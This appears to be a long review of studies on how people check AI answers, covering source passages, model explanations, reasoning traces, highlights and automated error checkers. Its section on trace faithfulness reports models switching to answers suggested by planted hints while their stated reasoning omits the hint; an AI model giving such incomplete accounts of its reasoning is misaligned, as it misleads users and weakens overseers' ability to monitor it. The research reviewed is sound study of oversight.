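Missing context has caused this kind of problem in medical summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model's summary of a simulated patient record gave the patient's worsening condition as the reason for increasing diabetes medication. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the initial dose of metformin. The follow-up blood test had not yet been done. A display that highlighted only the dose increase would have seemed to support the summary.

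The system may also show the wrong passage. A patient's record can contain the same blood test dozens of times, with different results. If the display puts last year's result beside a claim about this year's, the user may misjudge whether the claim is correct. Showing the date and a few surrounding lines would help the user notice the mismatch.

Finally, the document itself may be wrong, in which case an answer that reports it faithfully is untrue but contains no context error. One participant who used the climate assistant called its responses about hydrogen misleading and factually incorrect, and another complained of outdated sources. The software measures only agreement with the documents, so a false statement gets a full score if the model quotes it exactly. Showing the passage could make users less likely to look for an outside source, because it gives the false claim visible support.

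### Passages, full articles and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can check answers against a document when given different kinds of help. They gave 162 US adults three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, a model had filled in five fields: where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the researchers found and what they recommended. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

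The model's original answers were all accurate, so the team had it write plausible wrong ones. One wrong answer about a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, gave the location as Alberta instead of Scotland. Another changed the figures in the real finding, which was that feeding predators elsewhere cut nest losses from 53 to 22 percent. On average, 30 percent of the answers participants saw were wrong.

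Each participant had one of three kinds of help. A third could open and search the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked as most relevant to the field and the answer. The rest saw an explanation from a language model that the team had prompted to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why the answer was incorrect, and the team kept those explanations.

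| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The third row shows that people with explanations accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, although only about 70 percent were right. Someone who looked only at the first two rows might choose the explanation because it was fastest and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

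These figures are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each group caught. Let c be the share of right answers that people accepted and d the share of wrong answers that they rejected. With 70 percent of answers right,

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − d).

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c and gives

d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6.

For the group with three paragraphs, d is 0.5 + (0.831 − 0.647) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.81. Putting d into the first equation gives c, and we can then use c to find the share of right answers that people rejected.

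| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Mistaken judgments per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 14 (8 errors missed, 6 right answers rejected) |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 17 (6 missed, 11 rejected) |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 19 (18 missed, 1 rejected) |

Overall accuracy didn't show the difference clearly because the groups made opposite kinds of mistake. People with explanations missed three times as many errors as people with paragraphs, but they made up for most of this by accepting nearly every right answer. These estimates assume that exactly 30 percent of each group's answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues also analyzed the wrong answers separately and confirmed the main result, with the explanation group doing significantly worse than both other groups. The smaller gap between paragraphs and the full article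 is less certain.

User ratings also favored the explanation. On a scale of 1 to 7, people who saw it rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4, compared with 4.3 for people who saw paragraphs and 4.1 for those who saw the full article. They also found their supporting material significantly more useful than people with the full article did. Confidence in individual judgments was nearly the same in all three groups.

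This was a hard test for explanations because the model had instructions to defend each answer and participants had no other text to consult. Participants had also read that a different AI would check the answer. An explanation that gives the evidence for and against the answer might do less harm.

The experiment's results also make all three kinds of help look better than they should, because the team excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting material. The results therefore show what happens when people look at a passage, but not how often they would look. In the Theta experiment on source links, most participants never opened a link. Showing the passage beside the claim avoids that problem, though it takes up space.

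### Answers that combine material

Irons and colleagues compared the two short fields, location and technology, with the three longer ones, where the answer was a list or a summary. For the short fields, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For the longer fields, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

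People shown paragraphs accepted fewer of the longer answers than people shown the full article, while people shown explanations accepted far more. A list of threats to an animal may draw on five paragraphs, and a reader who can see only three of them cannot confirm every item. Irons and colleagues suggest that people in this position preferred to reject the answer. People shown explanations seem to have accepted it because that was easier. The team did not plan this comparison, so it needs repeating.

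One remedy is to let users open the full document from the passage. Another is to split a long answer into separate claims and show a passage for each. That would work for a list, but not for a claim about the whole document, such as "the report recommends no changes to staffing", because no single passage can show that something is absent.

### When explanations contain source material

Explanations can also improve detection, depending on what they contain. In *Fact or Fiction?*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 97 people in an online experiment to identify false answers from a RAG system. Participants detected them more accurately with "factual" or "analogical" explanations than with none, but needed more time and mental effort.

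Reinhard, Li and colleagues, in *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, define a factual explanation as one that shows the sources behind an answer, for example as referenced paragraphs, and an analogical explanation as one that shows similar cases from the same database. If the experiment used the terms in the same way, both kinds gave people material to compare with the answer. By contrast, the explanations that Irons and colleagues tested mainly gave people another model's assessment of the answer.

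The difference in time fits this reading, because comparing an answer with a source takes more work than accepting a verdict. But people may not make that comparison outside an experiment. When eight experienced users tried a prototype for customer support at a phone company, they wanted clickable sources, and one asked for text snippets to judge posts from a forum. They found the similar cases long and cluttered. Some also took a risky shortcut, assuming the original answer was right if the system's alternative answer agreed with it and wrong if it differed.

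### Highlighting the relevant words

In the one experiment that measured detection, highlighting the words to compare made people faster but much worse at noticing wrong answers. *HoT* reports the experiment, in which 63 students each judged ten worked answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with up to two minutes for each. One group saw matching highlights on facts in the question and the answer, while the other saw the same material without highlights.

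| Display | Time per answer | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 62.4 seconds | 27.8% | 21.2% |
| Highlights | 47.3 seconds | 45.2% | 15.5% |

The highlights made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. *HoT* points out that models are usually right, so highlights could still raise the overall share of correct judgments. On these figures, they would if more than about 75 percent of answers were right.

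A likely reason is that the model chose what to highlight. The highlighted facts may be real and correctly copied, while the error lies in how the model used them or in a fact it overlooked. A reader who follows the highlights then sees the same selection of evidence that produced the wrong answer. The paper combines the results for arithmetic and reading, and only some of the errors would have been context errors, so the size of the effect may differ for documents.

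Two other studies compared a basic passage or citation display with a more detailed one, measured trust on the same scale, and got opposite results. In the study by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 26 creative professionals edited scripts with the climate assistant. In the basic version, numbered citations opened the source documents. The detailed version also let people click a quotation to see it in the source, and coloured each quotation by how well it matched. Trust was higher with the detailed version, at 5.11 out of 7 compared with 4.58. People also hovered over citations about six times as often, but did not open significantly more documents.

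In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to edit two model-written drafts of about 300 words, using four papers about missions to Mars. The basic interface showed the source text behind each highlighted part of a chatbot's answer. The PaperTrail interface split the answer and the papers into individual claims. It showed which claims in the answer were supported, which were unsupported, and which claims in the papers the answer had left out. Trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68.

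The difference may come from what each display showed. In the climate assistant, about 94 percent of quotations had a green mark for a strong match, so people mostly saw confirmation, while PaperTrail drew attention to gaps. Neither study counted the errors that participants found, so neither shows whether people's trust became more accurate.

Despite their doubts, PaperTrail's users did not edit the draft significantly more than users of the basic interface. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared each edited text with the draft, using a score of 1 for no changes and lower scores for more rewriting. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the basic interface. This score doesn't show whether the edits fixed errors, since someone could correct the only false number with a single change, or rewrite every sentence and keep that number. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use,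 and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning it in a limited time may have taken attention away from the editing.

### Medical and legal documents

The 46 clinicians and medical students who tried the click-to-inspect summaries rated the interface 86 out of 100 for usability. They said it let them check the statements that mattered without scrolling through whole notes or losing their place. They focused on statements that were important or unexpected, which is a sensible way to save time, but they would miss a false statement that looked routine. Parambath and colleagues did not measure how many errors people found.

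*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the medical record, and for others they also had a model's summary with references to the original notes. They answered 86.7 percent of questions correctly with the summary and 88.1 percent without it, and took 9.5 minutes with it and 10.3 minutes without it. Neither difference was significant.

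When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5 percent of the questions. They valued the references, but these were at the bottom of the page, and one suggestion was to show each source on hover. Every summary in the experiment included references, so the results cannot show whether the references prevented mistakes.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes omissions as the main problem with tools that summarise clinical notes, and as harder to detect than invented information. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, compared model-written summaries with the full source texts to find important sentences that the summaries had left out. They found only 50.4 percent of the known omissions.

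*CARE* also tested software that marks possible omissions in the source. With it, coverage rose to 79.0 percent, but this counts every omission the software marked, even if the clinician did not act on it. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, which was not significant. A display that starts from the claims in the summary would presumably do worse on both measures.

For legal documents, the available evidence concerns the matching software. In one of the collections that Lin and colleagues used, made up of commercial contracts, retrieving a tenth of the contract was enough to reproduce GPT-4o's answer in 62 percent of cases, and the sentences that GPT-4o itself identified were enough in 71 percent. A lawyer who read only those sentences would therefore often see text that did not account for the answer. Contracts also often place exceptions and definitions many pages from the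 clause they modify, so the surrounding paragraph may not contain them either.

### How common context errors are

Measured error rates depend on the task and on what researchers count. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. They classed 1.47 percent as hallucinations and found an omission rate of 3.45 percent. They judged that 44 percent of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

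If 1.47 percent of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, a 20-sentence note has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.9853²⁰) of containing at least one.

More recent systems still make such errors. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes software that turns mental-health records into timelines. In a check that two psychiatric clinicians helped with, 3.96 percent of the events were errors. At least 5.9 percent of the climate assistant's quotations were wrong, and the team did not check the ones that matched well. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports confused dates, invented values and misread task statuses. The tool's developers now show the underlying data with each summary. These studies cover different models, documents and units, so their error rates cannot be used to rank today's assistants.

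Error rates this low change what the Irons results would mean in practice. Suppose 4 percent of answers are wrong and people behave as they did in that experiment. For 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong, the estimates above give:

| What people see | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Judgments that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 11 | 88 | 90% |
| Three paragraphs | 8 | 152 | 84% |
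| Model's explanation | 24 | 19 | 96% |

The explanation now has by far the highest overall accuracy, although its users still miss most of the errors. Passages would be the better choice for a medical record, where a rejected answer needs a second look but a missed error may harm the patient. For a low-stakes task, 152 unnecessary rejections could outweigh the benefit of catching 16 more errors. People who met only one error in 25 answers would probably become less suspicious. They would then reject fewer correct answers, but they might also stop reading the passages.

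## Does showing the reasoning expose logical errors?

Showing the steps behind an answer can expose a logical error if there are few steps and the reader knows enough to check them. In two experiments, people found between half and nearly all of the errors that researchers had planted in short worked solutions, depending on the format. Readers are much worse at noticing a missing step. When a problem is too hard for them to check, seeing the model's reasoning seems to help them accept right answers but not reject wrong ones.

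### Two uses of a reasoning trace

A reader can treat a reasoning trace as a worked solution and check whether each step follows from the ones before. They can also treat it as a report of what led the model to its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. A faithful trace can still be wrong, so faithfulness doesn't establish that the reasoning is valid.

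The model that was given 2x + 3 = 11 wrote 2x = 8 and then x = 3. A reader can catch the division error even if the written steps had no effect on the model's answer.

A model's stated reasoning can also be free of errors but omit what determined the answer. Suppose a user asks which of two medicines is better and mentions that a professor favours one of them. The model picks that one because of the remark, but supports it with true statements about the medicine and never mentions the professor. Checking the steps reveals no errors, but the user has mistaken a repetition of the opinion in their prompt for independent advice.

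To find a logical error, the reader therefore needs a trace that contains the steps the conclusion depends on, in a form they can follow, but the trace doesn't have to be faithful.

### The same solution in four formats

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how much the form in which reasoning is shown matters. They used school maths problems. One asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. The correct solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies to get 50 square feet. A faulty solution might convert 60 inches to 6 feet.

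The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each solution into four formats. The baseline was ordinary step-by-step text. The interactive text version showed one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. A program-like version wrote each step as a line of simplified code that the user could step through, as in a debugger. The graph version drew the quantities as boxes linked by operations. All three interactive versions kept the problem and a short summary of its numbers in a side panel, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

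The team recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four whose average time per question was under 20 seconds or over 400. Each of the remaining 125 used one format to judge ten solutions, each four to seven steps long. One solution was correct. The other nine each contained a different type of planted error, such as wrong arithmetic, a misquoted figure, a missing step or a step that contradicted another. Participants said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

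| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive format did significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The interactive formats did not differ significantly in how many solutions people judged correctly, and no single type of error showed a significant difference between formats. No two formats differed significantly in time, although the paper's abstract describes the interactive formats as faster. The paper also prints the same test result for judgments, located steps and time, which is probably a mistake in at least two of the three places, but it gives separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

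The first column of results is weaker evidence than the second. Nine out of ten solutions were wrong, so a participant who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 percent, more than any of the groups. For the second column, participants had to name the wrong step out of four to seven, which someone who guesses is unlikely to do. Neither column measures whether the interactive formats made people reject sound reasoning. Each person saw only one correct solution, so there were only about 31 judgments of sound reasoning per format.

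Interactive text, which kept the wording in sentences, closed about two thirds of the gap between ordinary text and the graph in locating faulty steps. Much of the benefit may therefore come from features shared by the three interactive formats, such as the side panel and the colours, rather than from the diagram itself. The experiment did not test these features separately. Coloured highlights made people accept more wrong answers in the *HoT* experiment, but Zhou and colleagues' students had more reason to keep checking because they had to name the faulty step and nearly every solution had one.

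Participants gave the graph the highest ratings for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction. They found the program-like version the most engaging, and interactive text was the format they most wanted to use for studying maths. Ordinary text came last on engagement, future use and satisfaction. Among the graph's users, 97 percent were neutral or positive about showing the solution step by step, compared with 57 percent of those who had the program-like version. Each participant saw only one format, so none of them compared the formats directly.

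### When more structure makes errors harder to find

In a later experiment, people detected errors best when the reasoning was shown as ordinary steps, though they preferred a different format. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) describes how 50 people looked for errors in reasoning written by GPT-5. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts from several passages. Each planted error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

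There were six formats, all static. One gave the answer with little or no working, and another gave simple steps. For a third, the model attempted the problem several times, and users saw one attempt that reached the majority answer, with a score for how many agreed. In the other three, the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, split the problem into smaller questions, or filled in a general template for that kind of problem.

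| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Majority of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

With the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, people failed to locate more than four in ten errors. The format that splits the problem into smaller questions got the most votes for making errors easy to locate and encouraging critical evaluation. It did help people locate errors, but people using it also reported the most errors that weren't there.

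These percentages are rough. Each participant looked for errors in six versions of a single problem, so every rate rests on fewer than 50 judgments. Someone who had worked out the problem in one format could also use that knowledge in the next.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning came last in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which kept the same solution and changed how people viewed it, but first in Lim and colleagues' experiment, which changed the reasoning text itself. A plan or template adds statements that the reader has to understand and compare with the working, and readers can miss an error where the two connect. Lim and colleagues' traces were also shorter, with fewer than four steps on average, so readers had less need of buttons and colours to keep their place. The results are compatible if the best design keeps the steps simple and uses the interface to help people move between them.

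### Missing steps and confident wording

Both experiments used problems with definite answers. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used moral judgments, which readers can't check by calculation. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with an explanation. Some explanations were sound, but in others the team had removed a needed step, inserted a contradiction, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text.

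| Explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction, which gives the reader two statements to compare, as the inconsistent explanations in the Theta experiment did. People reported an error in explanations with a missing step only 24 percentage points more often than in sound ones, although some may have thought the missing premise too obvious to need stating. The fault people were worst at spotting may also be the one they meet most often. When GPT-5.2 classified the faults in unaltered explanations from six models, missing steps were the most common.

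People also reported errors more often when the wording was less confident, in 50.4 percent of explanations with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" and 40.5 percent of those with phrases such as "without doubt". Both figures include logically sound explanations, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording barely changed people's agreement with the verdict or their stated trust, so a survey of trust would not have shown its effect on detection.

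Among people who saw a flawed explanation, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who didn't. The average for sound explanations was 3.23. The experiment had no group that saw a verdict without an explanation, so it can't show whether seeing the reasoning helps people judge verdicts.

### When the problem is too hard to check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports an experiment that did include such a group. The participants were high school graduates, and the questions came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry sections of a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants knew the subjects well enough to follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every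 correct judgment. The experiment had five groups of 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 54.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% |

In the paper's figures, people who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. This is an improvement, but the trace did not help them detect errors. The paper concludes that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, a stronger claim than its figures support.

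Showing arguments for and against the answer led to the lowest overreliance, while showing only arguments in its favour, like the model-written explanations that Irons and colleagues tested, led to the highest. Each rate comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The full trace and the two-sided arguments led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4 percent, but only because half the answers were wrong. With a more accurate model, the trace would lead to more correct judgments, but users would still accept fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments.

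Participants also said whether the explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They rated 56.5 percent of full traces helpful, the lowest share for any type of explanation, and 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A muddled trace may therefore help warn users of a wrong answer, and an interface that tidies it up could remove that warning.

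An earlier experiment, reported in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), raised the possibility that a good explanation does harm when the answer is wrong. The 136 participants saw short passages with questions and answers, and half of the answers were wrong. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The correct answer in the passage was Khagan, but the screen showed "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", a phrase from the same sentence. The machine answers came from BERT, an older language model that selects its answer from the text. Depending on their group, participants saw highlighted words, a written explanation or no explanation. ChatGPT wrote some of the explanations, following instructions to explain why the given answer was correct.

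Across all groups, people accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 5 percent of the right ones, even though they could see the passage. On the questions used for written explanations, they judged 67.5 percent of answers correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, 72.5 percent with none and 76.7 percent with explanations by other people. These differences were not significant.

The evidence that explanations were persuasive is correlational. People who trusted the AI more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues call this a dilemma, because an explanation that people value will mislead them whenever it supports a wrong answer. Their interpretation is plausible, but half of the answers were wrong, so anyone inclined to distrust machines would have scored well with or without explanations.

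### Long traces and summaries

The traces in these experiments on planted errors had a handful of steps, but models trained to reason at length write far more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 12 such models. The median trace ranged from 827 tokens (roughly 600 words) for MiniMax-M2.5 to 3,818 tokens (roughly 2,900 words) for OLMo-3-7B-Think.

In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in long reasoning traces described the traces as repetitive and badly organised. They lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself, branched off or jumped ahead. Some began by examining the initial plan and others went to the key assumptions, while one treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Self-correction can also lead readers to report errors that the answer doesn't contain, for example when the model writes x = 3, tests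 it and changes it to 4, but the reader stops at the first line.

A summary solves the problem of length but can leave out what the reader needs to check. The faulty working on the equation might become "I isolated x and solved for its value", which shows none of the steps. The summary could also omit an abandoned attempt that showed how uncertain the result was, or introduce an error of its own. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of the full traces. In its experiment, people shown summaries rejected more right answers than people shown full traces and accepted slightly fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote those summaries, so the companies' own may work better or worse.

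The final answer may not follow from the trace. If the working ends with x = 4 but the answer given is 3, a reader who checks only the working will miss the mismatch, though it is obvious when the two are compared. If the interface shows a summary instead of the full trace, even that comparison is unreliable, because the summary may report 3 when the trace reached 4.

A faulty step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Two mistakes can cancel out, or the conclusion may not depend on the bad step. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research that found only a loose relationship between correct reasoning traces and correct answers. A reader who finds an error in the steps has good reason to work out the answer again before rejecting it.

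### Does the trace report what drove the answer?

Researchers can't read a model's actual reasons directly, so they plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it. The measure is

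faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues obtained rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and a second method combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models. These are six of the twelve:

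| Model | Faithful, according to keywords and panel | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The average faithfulness rate was 82.6 percent when judged by keywords and the panel, and 69.7 percent when judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by the first method and seventh by the second. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's rate was nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how far users can trust a model's account of its reasoning.

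How often models acknowledged a hint varied widely by type. They acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but 53.9 percent of the professor's opinions and 35.5 percent of claims that the model had given the same answer before. Social pressure of this kind is common in ordinary conversations, so a user who wants independent advice has reason to ask the question without first saying which answer they expect.

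Users who see only the answer miss much of what the trace would have told them. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the visible answers separately for words connected with the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of 10,506 influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

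With GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0 percent of the traces contained such words, but none of the answers did. The search was crude because it counted words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for unrelated reasons, especially in a long trace. Young didn't test summaries, so it is unknown what share of these acknowledgments they would include.

Other tests don't need a hint. A model might say yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies and found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

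*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints directly into the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. If the answers then change, the trace helps produce them and isn't just an explanation written afterwards. As the title indicates, traces do influence answers, but the models don't acknowledge it.

How much this matters for logical errors depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task well. In a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later, so the trace probably shows the real work. But when a multiple-choice question includes a hint, the model can take the suggested answer without any working. The same paper cites research in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled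 on an answer, so the late steps a reader checks no longer affected the result.

Users can't easily look up how faithful their assistant's stated reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently. Google DeepMind has studied the subject but does not systematically include results in its safety reports.

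### Letting software check the steps

Users can catch some errors without reading the reasoning. The simplest check is to put the answer back into the problem. If a model is given 2x + 3 = 11 and answers x = 3, the left side comes to 9, so the answer is wrong wherever the mistake occurred. An interface could run this check automatically or recompute each line of arithmetic. The check has to use the user's original problem, because if the model misread the equation as 2x + 5 = 11, x = 3 would fit the misread version.

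A model can also write a short program and let a computer run it. Young describes one such method, Faithful CoT by Lyu and colleagues, which translates a question into code or formal logic before solving it. The displayed steps are then the ones that produced the result, so this part of the reasoning is faithful by design. The translation can still be wrong. For the bathroom, a correct program computes (10 × 6 ÷ 12) × (20 × 6 ÷ 12) and returns 50. If the model leaves out both divisions by 12, the computer will return 7,200 without an error message, and the interface may label it as square feet. The user no longer has to check the arithmetic but still has to check the formula, much as with the specifications that Gathani and colleagues had models fill in. The method also works only for questions that can be expressed as code, which rules out most of the moral judgments in Park and colleagues'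 experiment.

Proof checkers test reasoning the most strictly. An author writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a language that a computer can read, such as Lean. The checker accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, basic assumptions and results it has already accepted. It therefore catches missing steps as reliably as false ones, whereas human readers in Park and colleagues' experiment missed most of the omissions.

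People may have to read very little of a proof that software can check. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person about 16 years to read at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

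Mathematicians still have to read the statement at the top and the definitions it uses to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a known set of trivial ones, lie on a single line. If the formal version had accidentally covered only zeros up to some height, Lean would also have accepted a proof of that much weaker claim.

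## Should the interface flag suspected errors and say which kind they are?

Flagging suspected errors can help people when the checker is accurate. In the experiment that tested this most directly, marking doubtful sentences in one colour raised scores on a comprehension quiz from 78.1 to 84.4 percent. Using a different colour for each of two kinds of error raised scores to 87.5 percent, but that further gain may be due to chance. The checker in that experiment flagged every planted error. Most checkers miss some, and the text they leave unmarked may look more reliable than it is.

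An error flag comes from a separate check, which may use evidence that the answering model did not have or did not use, so it can catch errors that the model made with high confidence.

### How a checker labels a claim

A model might reply that Edison developed the first practical telephone and invented the light bulb. A checker first splits this reply into two claims, because one could be true and the other false. It then looks for evidence on each claim, either in a document the user supplied or through a search. It compares each claim with the evidence and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

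Some checkers make the comparison with a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Others give the claim and the evidence to a general-purpose model and ask for a verdict. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, describes a version that retrieves five passages for each claim. It multiplies the probability that the claim follows from a passage by the passage's relevance, and keeps the highest result. To score a whole answer, it averages over the claims:

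suspicion = 1 − average support per claim.

An average can hide a single error. If nine claims have a support score of 0.98 and the tenth has 0.02, the suspicion score is about 0.12, the same as for an answer whose ten claims all score 0.88. To show users where an error is, an interface has to keep each claim's score.

As with source links, a claim can be true even if the search finds no support for it. The interface will label a true statement unverifiable if the search misses the right page.

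The three labels suit factual and context errors, where the checker can compare the claim with an outside text. For instruction errors, the checker has to compare the answer with each constraint in the request. For logical errors, it has to compare the claims with each other, and an answer with 20 claims contains 190 pairs. Checking every pair would still miss a contradiction that appears only when three claims are combined.

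### Accuracy on each type of error

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six checkers on 9,852 items, sorted by Huang and colleagues' classification. Five of the checkers are decision models, which return only a verdict and its probability, and the sixth, gpt-6-sol, is a general-purpose model. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed. Guessing would score 50 percent.

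| Type of error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error, contradiction | 81.6% | 78.9% |
| Factual error, fabrication | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Context error | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Logical error | 77.1% | 73.3% |
| Instruction error | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Logical and instruction errors were the hardest for both, but each type had its own test material, so some of the difference may come from the tests. For example, all six checkers did 12 to 18 points better on fabrications than on contradictions in a collection where GPT-4o had planted the errors. They showed no consistent gap in a collection of errors that models had made by themselves, so planted fabrications may be easier to spot.

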